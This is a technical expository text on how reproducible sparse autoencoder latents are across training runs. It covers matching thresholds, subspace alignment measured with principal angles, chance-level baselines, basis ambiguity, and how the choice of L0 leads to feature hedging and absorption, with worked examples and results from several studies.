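Agreement depended heavily on how often a latent fired. The rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners. The most common ones, which fired more than 26,700 times per million, averaged 0.96. The relationship was less consistent in Paulo and Belrose's data. Most of the rarest latents had no partner there either, but a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents that had a partner in every run.

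Latent pairs with high cosines also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each latent in a pair and another model rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the gap is large.

Their main argument for reporting a score is practical. Labeling thousands of latents is a lot of work, and if the latents don't reappear, someone has to do it again for every new SAE. Researchers who steer a model with a latent, or remove one to see what happens, also usually assume that the latent is more than an accident of one training run.

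Paulo and Belrose instead take the disagreement between runs as a reason to treat an SAE as one useful way to divide up activation space, rather than expect a definitive list of features from it. Song and colleagues answer that a useful division is more useful if it is stable. They accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but want evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety. In the published version, they add that in a one-off project, the money for extra runs may be better spent on longer training. That seems reasonable, although a project whose conclusion depends on one particular latent would still have to check that latent.

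Song and colleagues also report that agreement was a practical lower bound on recovery in their synthetic experiments. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, recovery was 0.95 and agreement was 0.77. With 80 latents for 800 planted features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. They explain the gap in the larger dictionary, which has more latents than features, by noting that several latents can fit one feature about equally well, so different runs learn different ones. The way the scores are averaged may also contribute, since recovery covers only the 80 latents paired with a feature, while agreement covers all 160.

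But this lower bound isn't a general rule, since two stuck SAEs that both learn only northeast agree perfectly without recovering east or north.

### Differences between models, layers and SAE types

The studies differ on which type of SAE is most reproducible. TopK SAEs had the highest PW-MCC of the seven types that Song and colleagues compared, but SAEs with an L1 penalty did better in the other two studies. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an L1 SAE with 62 active latents had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable latents, compared with 52% and 10% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. However, the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 compared with 0.89).

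Song and colleagues trace the low score of their L1 SAEs to many latents that rarely fire and match poorly with latents in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives dead latents, which might have left their SAEs with few such latents. The studies also used different models and layers and chose their settings differently, so it isn't clear why their scores differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured reappearance in three language models with dictionaries of several sizes. For TopK SAEs, the percentages of unstable and stable latents were:

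| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9 | 8.8 | 33.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 48.4 | 43.3 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 42.1 | 63.4 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 46.1 | 45.6 |
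| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 65.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 50.9 |

The larger dictionaries had a smaller share of stable latents in seven of the nine cases, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that agreement falls with width. But the unstable share fell in four cases and rose in five, so widening a dictionary doesn't simply turn stable latents into unstable ones. In layer 7 of Pythia, nearly half of the latents in the largest dictionary were unstable, compared with under 10% at half that width. This jump could be a quirk of training, so the result is worth replicating before anyone bases a theory on it.

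Deeper layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally had fewer unstable latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap in Pythia was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. In the main experiment's setting, layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, 8.0% of latents are unstable and 44.7% are stable in this table, but the figures are 9.8% and 52.2% in the comparison of SAE types, which nominally uses the same SAEs.

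### What a threshold of 0.7 lets through

All these percentages depend on the threshold. A cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, since the angle is about 46 degrees and only about half of a direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along its match. Matches this loose aren't transitive. A latent in run A can match one in run B, which matches one in run C, even though the latents in A and C are perpendicular.

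Raising the threshold necessarily lowers the share of stable latents and raises the share of unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and the order of the SAE types stayed the same, with L1 SAEs the most stable and TopK SAEs well below them. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. At most thresholds, hardly any of the latents were stable, so a loose threshold doesn't produce stability by itself. Comparisons made at one threshold are therefore fairly safe, but a statement such as "52% of latents are stable" needs to include the threshold. Even a strict threshold tests only direction, and Li suggests also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output.

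The threshold also determines whether a rotated set of directions registers as a match. The east and north latents and their northeast and northwest counterparts, with best cosines of 0.71, match at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75. With three perpendicular directions, even 0.7 is too strict. Suppose one run learns the three coordinate axes and another learns

(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3

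The second run's three directions also have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so they span the same three-dimensional space as the first run's. But no direction in one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so matching them one at a time counts all three latents as missing.

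## Measuring whether two sets of directions span the same subspace

Subspace alignment gives these two runs a perfect score. Calculating the score requires choosing which latents to include and how many dimensions to keep, and a careless choice can produce a high score for runs that have nothing in common.

### From a group of latents to a subspace

Start with a group of m latents in run A. Scale their decoder directions to length one and stack them as the columns of a matrix D_A, which has d rows, one for each dimension of the activation space. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into three parts:

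D_A = V S Uᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The squared length of the group's decoder directions, summed over all m latents, is largest along v₁. Among directions perpendicular to v₁, it is largest along v₂, and so on. The diagonal of S holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and σᵢ² is the summed squared length along vᵢ. U describes how the individual latents combine, and the comparison doesn't need it. This is much like principal component analysis, except that the input is decoder directions instead of activations and the mean isn't subtracted.

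Next, choose a rank r, which is the number of dimensions to keep, and call the first r columns of V the matrix V_A. The projection onto their span is

P_A = V_A V_Aᵀ

P_A depends on the subspace, not on the axes chosen within it. If T rotates the r columns of V_A among themselves, then T Tᵀ is the identity, so (V_A T)(V_A T)ᵀ = V_A T Tᵀ V_Aᵀ = V_A V_Aᵀ = P_A.

The same steps give V_B and P_B for a group of latents in run B. Two scores then compare the groups:

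subspace alignment = trace(P_A P_B) / r

captured share of B by A = ‖P_A D_B‖² / ‖D_B‖²

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of all its squared entries. Every column of D_B has length one, so ‖D_B‖² equals the number of latents in B's group. The captured share is therefore the squared length of each latent's projection onto A's subspace, averaged over B's group.

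### Principal angles

The trace formula is an average over the principal angles between the two subspaces. *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (Qian, Expert and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of these angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in A's subspace and any direction in B's. The second, θ₂, is defined the same way, except that each direction must be perpendicular to the one already chosen from the same subspace. This continues until all r dimensions are used.

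Nobody has to carry out this search, because the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of the small matrix M = V_Aᵀ V_B. The link to the trace follows in one line:

trace(P_A P_B) = trace(V_A V_Aᵀ V_B V_Bᵀ) = trace(M Mᵀ) = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θᵣ

The second step moves V_A from the front of the product to the back, which leaves the trace unchanged. The third step holds because the trace of M Mᵀ is the sum of M's squared singular values. Dividing by r gives the mean squared cosine of the principal angles.

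In the example of the three directions, both sets are perpendicular, so M is simply the table of their cosines. Run A's directions are the coordinate axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, now taken as the first three of a larger space:

| | (2, 2, −1)/3 | (−1, 2, 2)/3 | (2, −1, 2)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| e₂ | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| e₃ | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The squared entries in each row add up to 1, so the squared entries in the whole table add up to 3, and the subspace alignment is 3/3 = 1. The squared cosines of the three principal angles also add up to 3. Since none can exceed 1, each must equal 1, so all three angles are zero.

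For a partial match, let run A span the plane of e₁ and e₂, and let run B span the plane of e₁ and a direction halfway up from e₂ towards e₃ and a bit beyond, at 60 degrees from e₂. The planes share e₁, so one principal angle is 0. The other is 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5. The alignment is

(1² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.625

The captured share can differ from the alignment because it depends on how B's latents are distributed within their plane. If nine of them point along e₁ and one along the tilted direction, A captures (9 + 0.25)/10 = 0.925 of their squared length. If one points along e₁ and nine along the tilted direction, A captures only 0.325. The alignment is 0.625 in both cases because it weights every dimension of the subspace equally. Captured share is usually the better choice when the question is how much of a group of latents another run covers, and alignment when the question is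 about the subspace itself, as with a DAS subspace.

Some papers use the chordal distance, which is the square root of the sum of sin²θᵢ. For two subspaces of dimension r, it equals √(r(1 − alignment)), so for a fixed r it decreases as alignment increases. Qian and colleagues combine three such distances into what they call a "subspace alignment measure", but a larger value means worse alignment.

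### The chance level

If r equals d, the subspace is the whole activation space, so it contains every other subspace and projecting onto it changes nothing. Qian and colleagues exclude this case from their definition because the distance is trivially zero. It is the main pitfall for SAEs because a whole dictionary normally spans the activation space. Selecting a subset of latents may not avoid the problem. For example, the unstable tenth of a TopK SAE from Gerasimov and colleagues has about 1,600 latents, twice as many as the space has dimensions.

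Chance overlap inflates scores well before r reaches d. If B's subspace is random, with no direction favored, the projection P_B keeps on average a fraction r/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. The trace of P_A P_B then averages r · r/d, and the alignment averages r/d. The captured share has the same chance level. In 768 dimensions, this is 0.07 for r = 50, 0.13 for r = 100 and 0.50 for r = 384.

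Random subspaces stay very close to this average. For r = 100 and d = 768, the standard deviation of the alignment is only about 0.002. A score of 0.15 would thus be almost impossible to get by chance, yet it would still mean that the subspaces have very little in common. Statistical significance is a low bar here, and it's more useful to ask how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score the runs cover:

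adjusted alignment = (alignment − chance) / (1 − chance)

For each of nine language models, Delisle and Tan selected the latents most closely aligned with the dominant direction of the activations, and compared the span of these latents in one run with the corresponding spans in four others. They reported the mean squared cosine of the principal angles alongside the chance level. When the subspaces have different dimensions p and q, there are min(p, q) principal angles, and the chance level becomes max(p, q)/d. The last column below shows their figures after the adjustment.

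| Model | Dimensions of the span | Alignment | Chance level | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia 160M | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
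| Gemma 2 2B | 585 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |

The three smallest models have the three highest raw scores and the three lowest adjusted scores. Their raw scores are high because their spans take up most of a small activation space. Qwen's raw score is less than half that of Pythia 70M, but its runs agree more after adjustment for chance.

Even the adjusted scores need care because of how Delisle and Tan chose the latents. They included every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was more than five times the median, and they estimated that about 13% of random directions would also meet that threshold. In GPT-2, 455 of 2,962 active latents (15%) met it, so the group probably contains many ordinary latents. Nearly half of GPT-2's latents had a direct match in another run, and each matched pair raises the alignment of the spans even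 without rotation. An alignment above chance therefore doesn't show that two runs have divided a shared subspace differently. To test for that, one should first remove the latents that match individually.

### Other ways to summarize the angles

Studies that use principal angles often summarize them differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compares DAS subspaces for variables that the language model Llama uses in tasks about cyclic concepts, and averages the cosines without squaring them. This makes small overlaps look larger. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random 16-dimensional subspaces have a mean squared cosine of 0.004, but a mean cosine of about 0.05. The study accounts for this by comparing its scores with those of 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. Like any average over the smaller subspace's angles, its measure also gives a perfect score when a small subspace lies inside a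 larger one.

Other papers report the principal angles themselves. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) draws random subspaces of matching rank in a space of about 4,000 dimensions and finds a mean principal angle of 88.7 degrees. Compared with that baseline, an observed angle of 85 degrees would be a clear sign of overlap, even though it is nearly perpendicular.

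*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses the median principal angle to compare layers of Gemma 2 2B, taking for each layer the span of the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These spans form distinct clusters for the early, middle and late layers, while the spans of 100 randomly chosen rarer latents have median angles near 90 degrees for every pair of layers. The rarer latents are a good control because they come from the same SAEs rather than being random vectors. However, the median angle would be 90 degrees even if two subspaces shared 40% of their dimensions exactly and were perpendicular in the rest, whereas the mean squared cosine would be 0.4.

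All of these measures need both groups of latents to be in the same activation space. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs from different models, such as Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M. Those models' activations have 512 and 768 dimensions, so there is no angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. They therefore paired latents whose activations were correlated on the same text, and applied singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which measures how well linear combinations of one set's coordinates correlate with linear combinations of the other's across the pairs. For almost all pairs of layers after the first, the score was higher than for random pairings (p ≤ 0.01). This shows that the latents within each set are arranged in a similar way. Two runs on the same model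 could have that property even if their latents lay in perpendicular subspaces, so SVCCA can't replace subspace alignment.

### The ceiling and the choice of rank

The captured share has an upper limit as well as a chance level. The best r-dimensional subspace for B's latents is the one from B's own SVD, and it captures

(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

of their squared length, where the σs are B's singular values. No subspace from another run can do better. If B's own top 100 dimensions capture 60% of its latents' squared length and A's top 100 dimensions capture 55%, A has done almost as well as possible, even though 45% is missing. The informative comparison is therefore between three numbers: the cross-run score, the within-run ceiling above it and the chance level r/d below it.

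Alignment has no such ceiling below 1, which makes it more fragile. When σᵣ and σᵣ₊₁ are nearly equal, a small difference between runs can change which of the two corresponding directions the SVD keeps. Alignment then drops, even though both directions were important in both runs. The captured share hardly changes, because the swapped directions carry about the same squared length.

How many dimensions should one keep? A common rule is to keep enough to reach a fixed share of the squared length, such as 90%. Another is to compute an effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a group of latents really uses. The version used by Gerasimov and colleagues turns the singular values into proportions and takes the exponential of their entropy:

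pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Singular values of 3 and 1 give 1.75, because the latents use the second dimension less. The safest option is to plot the score for every r instead of choosing one, because a conclusion that holds at only one rank is suspect.

Less obviously, ranking dimensions by their singular values can discard the direction that both runs share, and this can happen with the partly aligned latents that Delisle and Tan found. Suppose run A reconstructs a direction v with two latents at 75 degrees from it, one leaning towards u and the other towards −u. Run B does the same with another direction u′, perpendicular to both v and u. When both latents in a run fire equally, their sideways parts cancel and v remains. The cosine between any latent in A and any latent in B is cos² 75° = 0.067, so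 one-to-one matching detects no connection.

Both planes contain v, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the alignment at r = 2 is 0.5. But v accounts for only 6.7% of each latent's squared length, so the top singular direction is u in run A and u′ in run B, and the alignment at r = 1 is zero. The captured share at r = 2 is 0.067. From either of these last two numbers, a researcher would conclude that the runs have nothing in common, although both reconstruct the same signal exactly. The full list of principal angles reveals the shared direction. So does an SVD of what the latents jointly add to the reconstruction, because the components along u and u′ have already canceled there.

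This kind of cancellation is common in practice. Delisle and Tan added up the squared lengths of each latent's sideways contribution, then divided the total by the squared length of the contributions' sum. This ratio would be about 1 without systematic cancellation, and it was 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups of latents. For the groups that lean towards the dominant direction, it was 1.93 in Gemma 2 9B and 457 in Qwen.

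### Where the unstable latents are

Gerasimov and colleagues made the most extensive use of these measures on SAEs, across 96 GPT-2 runs. They selected the latents that almost never reappear in other runs, which removes the ones that match individually, and tested whether the remaining latents as a group occupy the same part of activation space in each run.

First, they compared the dimensions that the groups use. Larger groups tend to have a higher effective rank, so they drew equally large samples from each group:

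| Reappearance rate | Effective rank / 768 |
|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 |

Unstable latents use about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and stable ones about 620. As a fraction of the space, the stable latents' effective rank is about 0.8. The difference between the two groups is clear, and the fractions vary by only around 0.005 between runs. A set of 768 completely random directions would also have an effective rank of about 0.8, because random directions never spread out perfectly evenly, so this value doesn't show that the stable latents are concentrated. The unstable latents avoid some of the space but still use more than half of it, so the phrase "lower-rank subspaces" could give the wrong impression.

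For each pair of runs and every rank r, Gerasimov and colleagues then took the top r dimensions of one run's unstable latents and measured what share of the other run's unstable latents these dimensions captured. Averaged over all pairs, the cross-run curve stayed close to the within-run ceiling. The same was true for stable latents, as expected, since they reappear individually.

For the unstable latents, the small gap between the curves is evidence that the two runs' latents are not scattered independently and evenly over the space. Suppose each run's unstable latents were 1,600 independent random directions. A run's own top 384 dimensions would capture about 78% of their squared length, because those dimensions are fitted to that particular sample. Another run's top 384 dimensions would capture only 50%, and a gap that large would be obvious in the plot.

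It's harder to tell how much the two sets of directions overlap. The paper describes a random baseline for its synthetic data but not for these GPT-2 curves, and a high captured share is weaker evidence of overlap as r grows, because a random subspace captures more too. At r = 450, roughly the effective rank of the most unstable latents, a random subspace would already capture 59%. The low ranks are therefore more informative, since a captured share of 0.5 at r = 50 would be nearly eight times the chance level, while 0.9 at r = 450 would be only about one and a half times.

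Random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat, because all the latents were trained on the same activations and may favor the same parts of the space, whether or not they are stable. A stricter test would replace run A's unstable latents with the same number of its stable ones and measure how much of run B's unstable latents they capture. If the stable latents did nearly as well as the unstable ones, the shared subspace would be a general property of GPT-2's activations, and we would learn little from it about unstable latents.

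In a second experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether a latent is unstable from its decoder direction alone. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents the classifier finds. With enough runs to label the latents reliably, F1 reached about 0.73 for latents that never reappear and 0.67 for those with a rate of at most 0.1. If a tenth of latents were unstable, calling every latent unstable would score only 0.18. The classifier did almost as well on latents from a run it hadn't seen.

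Part of this transfer is expected, because stable latents are nearly the same vectors in every run. But unstable latents have no match in the other run, so the classifier can only identify them there by a property they share as a group. A linear classifier applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of coordinates, so it can pick out latents that tend to point towards one side of the space, whether or not they share a subspace. If the unstable latents filled a subspace evenly, with as many pointing one way as the other, no linear classifier could separate them from other latents spread evenly around the origin. The result shows that unstable latents tend to point towards the same side of the space, which is compatible with a shared subspace but is a much simpler property.

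### Many bases for one subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues favor basis ambiguity as the explanation. Many different sets of directions span the same subspace, and the training objective doesn't determine which set an SAE learns. Talukder and colleagues show this ambiguity for a linear autoencoder with encoder B and decoder A, which reconstructs x as A B x. Replacing A with A T and B with T⁻¹ B, for any rotation T, leaves the reconstruction unchanged because T and T⁻¹ cancel.

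Rotating the axes in an SAE usually changes how many latents have to fire, so most rotations make the solution worse. The choice of directions can remain ambiguous where the difference is small. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts that vary continuously along a curve or surface instead of lying along a single direction. They find that an SAE can capture such a concept with a compact group of latents whose span contains the whole shape, or with latents that each cover one region of it. Individual latents in a compact group may mean little by themselves, so Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching for groups of latents rather than single directions. For example, the days of the week can be arranged in a circle. Since SAE coefficients can't be negative, two latents can't reach every point in the circle's plane, but three latents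 spaced 120 degrees apart can, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 20 degrees gives an equally good solution for a TopK SAE that allows two of them to be active.

To find out whether basis ambiguity could produce unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues planted it in synthetic data. Their main example has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty are generic directions that can point anywhere. The other 20 all lie in one plane, which they build by multiplying a 20 × 2 matrix of coefficients by two fixed directions:

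W = [D ; U V], with D of size 80 × 32, U of size 20 × 2 and V of size 2 × 32

(U and V are the paper's notation, not parts of an SVD.) Each synthetic activation is the sum of eight features, all with strength one. TopK SAEs with different seeds learn to reconstruct these sums.

The latents for the 80 generic features had cosines close to 1 with the planted directions and reappeared in almost every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the planted directions poorly. But as a group they had a lower effective rank than the other latents, and their subspaces were clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces. The chance level for two planes in 32 dimensions is 2/32, or about 0.06. The same pattern appeared for other values of k and other ranks of the shared block.

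The SAE doesn't recover the 20 planted features because it can reconstruct the data without representing each one. When several features are active at once, they add up to a single vector in the plane, and a few latents can combine to produce any such vector, regardless of which features contributed to it.

But rotation within the plane can't fully explain a match rate of 25%, because latents that lie in the same plane would match more often than that. At the study's usual threshold of 0.7, a latent matches anything within 46 degrees on either side, which is a quarter of the circle. If another run had just three evenly spaced latents in the plane, a given direction in the plane would have a match about 76% of the time. With 20 randomly placed latents, it would almost always have one. The lower rate suggests that many of the latents assigned to the block lie partly outside the plane, perhaps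 because they mix block features with others or are left over once a few latents have covered the plane. Basis ambiguity alone is a better explanation for a low match rate in a larger subspace. In one with 450 dimensions, two randomly rotated sets of directions would almost never contain a match at 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the planted directions can be partly recovered from the data, even though the SAE missed them. They took activations for which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the reconstruction, and added that latent's contribution back:

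h − ĥ + ĝ ≈ g

Here ĝ is the unstable latent's contribution and g is the planted feature that was present. If the SAE has reconstructed the generic features correctly, they cancel out and only g is left. Sorting these leftovers into 20 clusters and using the cluster centers as new decoder directions brought the block substantially closer to the planted features. The procedure requires the number of features in the block, which is unknown for a real model. Freezing the new directions and retraining the encoder also did not improve explained variance, so training an SAE to reconstruct does not favor these directions.

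The synthetic model shows that a shared low-rank block is enough to produce latents that are individually unstable but reproducible as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

Another explanation fits the GPT-2 results about as well. Many of the unstable latents respond to fragments of spelling. English has thousands of these, and GPT-2 may represent them along thousands of different directions in one broad region of its activation space. An SAE with room for only some of them would learn a different subset in each run. The runs' subspaces would then agree closely, even though each run missed real directions that another found. Subspace alignment can't distinguish this from a rotated basis, because in both cases the latents differ but their spans coincide. Larger dictionaries might help, since extra latents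 should capture the missing directions but wouldn't make an arbitrary choice of axes consistent across runs. But a larger dictionary reduced the share of unstable latents in some layers and raised it in others.

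## Why alignment changes when reconstruction is traded for sparsity

A researcher has to choose both the size of the dictionary and how many latents may fire at once. Under a tight limit, each reconstruction uses fewer latents and is less accurate, and the SAE learns different directions. The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error is sometimes not the true one.

### A wrong dictionary with zero error

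Suppose a model has two perpendicular unit-length features, f₁ and f₂. Half of its activations are f₁ and the other half are f₁ + f₂. An SAE has two latents, and only one can fire on each input. It has no offsets, because the offset c could otherwise represent f₁, which is present in every activation.

If the latents point along f₁ and f₂, the SAE loses one feature whenever both are present. If one latent points along f₁ and the other along (f₁ + f₂)/√2, a single latent is enough for either input. The squared errors are:

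| Dictionary | Error on f₁ | Error on f₁ + f₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training to minimize the error therefore favors the mixed latent. Both dictionaries span the same plane, so the subspace alignment between them is 1. But half of the mixed latent's squared length lies along f₁ and half along f₂.

Now give the SAE only one latent in total. It has to serve both inputs, so the best direction is the one along which the activations have the most squared length. In the coordinates (f₁, f₂), the average of h hᵀ is

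(1, 0.5 ; 0.5, 0.5)

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1.309, and its eigenvector is (0.851, 0.526). The best latent points along this eigenvector. The activations have an average squared length of 1.5, so its error is 1.5 − 1.309 = 0.191, compared with 0.5 for a latent that points along f₁. With f₁ as a one-dimensional reference, the alignment is the squared cosine between the latent and f₁, which is 0.851² = 0.724, even though the latent still lies in the plane of f₁ and f₂.

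### Hedging and absorption

In *Sparse but Wrong*, feature hedging is when an SAE has too few latents and mixes correlated features into the latents it has. The single latent at (0.851, 0.526) is a small example. The paper also counts the mixing caused by a low L0 as a form of hedging.

The SAE with two latents shows absorption. In the example, f₂ never occurs without f₁, as when f₁ is "begins with S" and f₂ is the word "snake". The f₁ latent fires when f₁ occurs alone, but when f₂ is also present, the latent that mixes f₁ and f₂ fires instead. A researcher who labeled the f₁ latent "begins with S" would find that it doesn't fire on "snake".

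*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) measures absorption of first letters in GPT-2. It counts a case as full absorption when all the main latents for a letter stay below a set activation level while another latent accounts for a substantial part of the letter's representation. Even the lowest rate of full absorption among the three standard SAE types trained for the paper was 21.4%.

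Comparing decoder directions can't detect absorption, because the f₁ latent still points exactly along f₁. A comparison with human annotations can.

### When mixing lowers the score

Mixing lowers subspace alignment only when it adds directions outside the reference subspace. If every latent in a group is a mixture of the reference features, and the mixtures point in as many independent directions as the features do, the two spans are identical and the score is 1. The score of a mixed latent therefore depends on which features the researcher put in the reference. In the example, the mixed latent lies in the span of f₁ and f₂, so its alignment is 1 when the reference contains both features and 0.5 when it contains only f₂.

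Larger groups can hide a lot of mixing. Let m latents each track one of m perpendicular reference features fᵢ, and let each also contain the same outside feature g:

√(1 − γ²) fᵢ + γ g

The share of each latent's squared length that lies outside the reference is γ². But the difference between any two of these latents contains no g, so m − 1 of the group's dimensions lie fully inside the reference subspace. Only the direction of the latents' sum tilts out of it. The scores are

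alignment = 1 − γ² / (1 + (m − 1) γ²)

captured share of the latents = 1 − γ²

Suppose nine latents for words that begin with S have each absorbed the general direction for S, in equal parts with the word's own direction. Then γ² is 0.5, and the alignment with the nine word features is 0.9, although half of every latent's squared length lies along the general S direction. The captured share is 0.5. If each latent had instead absorbed a different outside feature, the alignment would also have been 0.5. When latents may have absorbed the same outside feature, the captured share is safer to report.

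### Too few active latents, and too many

In the worked example, two latents can reconstruct every input perfectly. *Sparse but Wrong* proves a more general result for SAEs without offsets whose encoder weights equal their decoder directions. If some inputs have more active features than k allows, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it.

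The proof tilts one latent slightly towards a feature that the SAE had to leave out. In the worked example, the f₁ latent of the true dictionary becomes f₁ + 0.1 f₂, rescaled to length one. The error on f₁ rises from 0 to 0.01, but the error on f₁ + f₂ falls from 1 to 0.80, so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.41. For a small tilt ε, the gain is proportional to ε and the loss to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the average error.

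Further tilting reduces the error until the latent reaches (0.851, 0.526). By then it has the larger projection on both inputs, so the f₂ latent never fires. Training that starts from the true dictionary could therefore stop at one mixed latent and one dead latent, with an error of 0.191, and never reach the solution with zero error.

The smallest experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* uses five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. The experiment uses BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 is an average and can be a fraction. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned the true features. At 1.8, the latents for the four mutually uncorrelated features all mixed in some of the fifth, even though training had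 started from the true dictionary. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

With a negative correlation, the latents mixed in a negative amount of the feature, and with no correlation they didn't mix. This doesn't quite fit the proof, which predicts positive mixing whenever two features sometimes occur together. The offsets in the trained SAEs probably explain the difference. An offset can supply the average amount of a feature that the SAE has to leave out. Mixing that feature into a latent then improves reconstruction only if the feature is more or less common than usual on the inputs that activate the latent. Negative mixing is more worrying for language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

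The paper's experiment used 50 planted features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 limited to 5, the SAE that blended features had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE types by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and the true dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

Comparing spans wouldn't have exposed the error either. The 50 features span a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional space, and all the activations lie in it. Fifty latents that mix the features in 50 independent ways span the same subspace, so their subspace alignment with the full set of true features is 1, even if every latent is wrong. Using only a few features at a time as the reference would expose more of the error, since much of the mixing would then be between features in the reference and features outside it.

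An L0 above the true value causes a different problem. At an L0 of 18, the SAE again mixed features, but many latents were still correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. The worked example suggests why too high an L0 leads to mixing. If f₁ points east, f₂ points north, and both latents can fire at once, the SAE can reconstruct both inputs exactly with any two latents whose directions enclose east and northeast. One latent can point east or somewhat south of east, and the other can point northeast, north or beyond. The true dictionary is one of these solutions, but the others have the same reconstruction error.

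Starting training with too low an L0 can also cause errors that remain after the L0 is corrected. *Sparse but Wrong* started some runs at an L0 of 20 and others at 2, then gradually moved both to the correct value of 11. The runs that started at 20 learned the true features, but those that started at 2 kept many mixed latents.

### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a measure that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of latents in one dictionary:

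c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If the true features are perpendicular, the cosine between any two correct latents is zero. If latents i and j both contain some of an outside feature, with coefficients γᵢ and γⱼ, their cosine becomes γᵢγⱼ. This mixing raises c_dec, so the L0 with the lowest c_dec should be the best. In the experiment with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed roughly there when the features were placed in 40 dimensions, where they can't all be perpendicular.

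The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents were somewhat mixed because the dictionary was too small.

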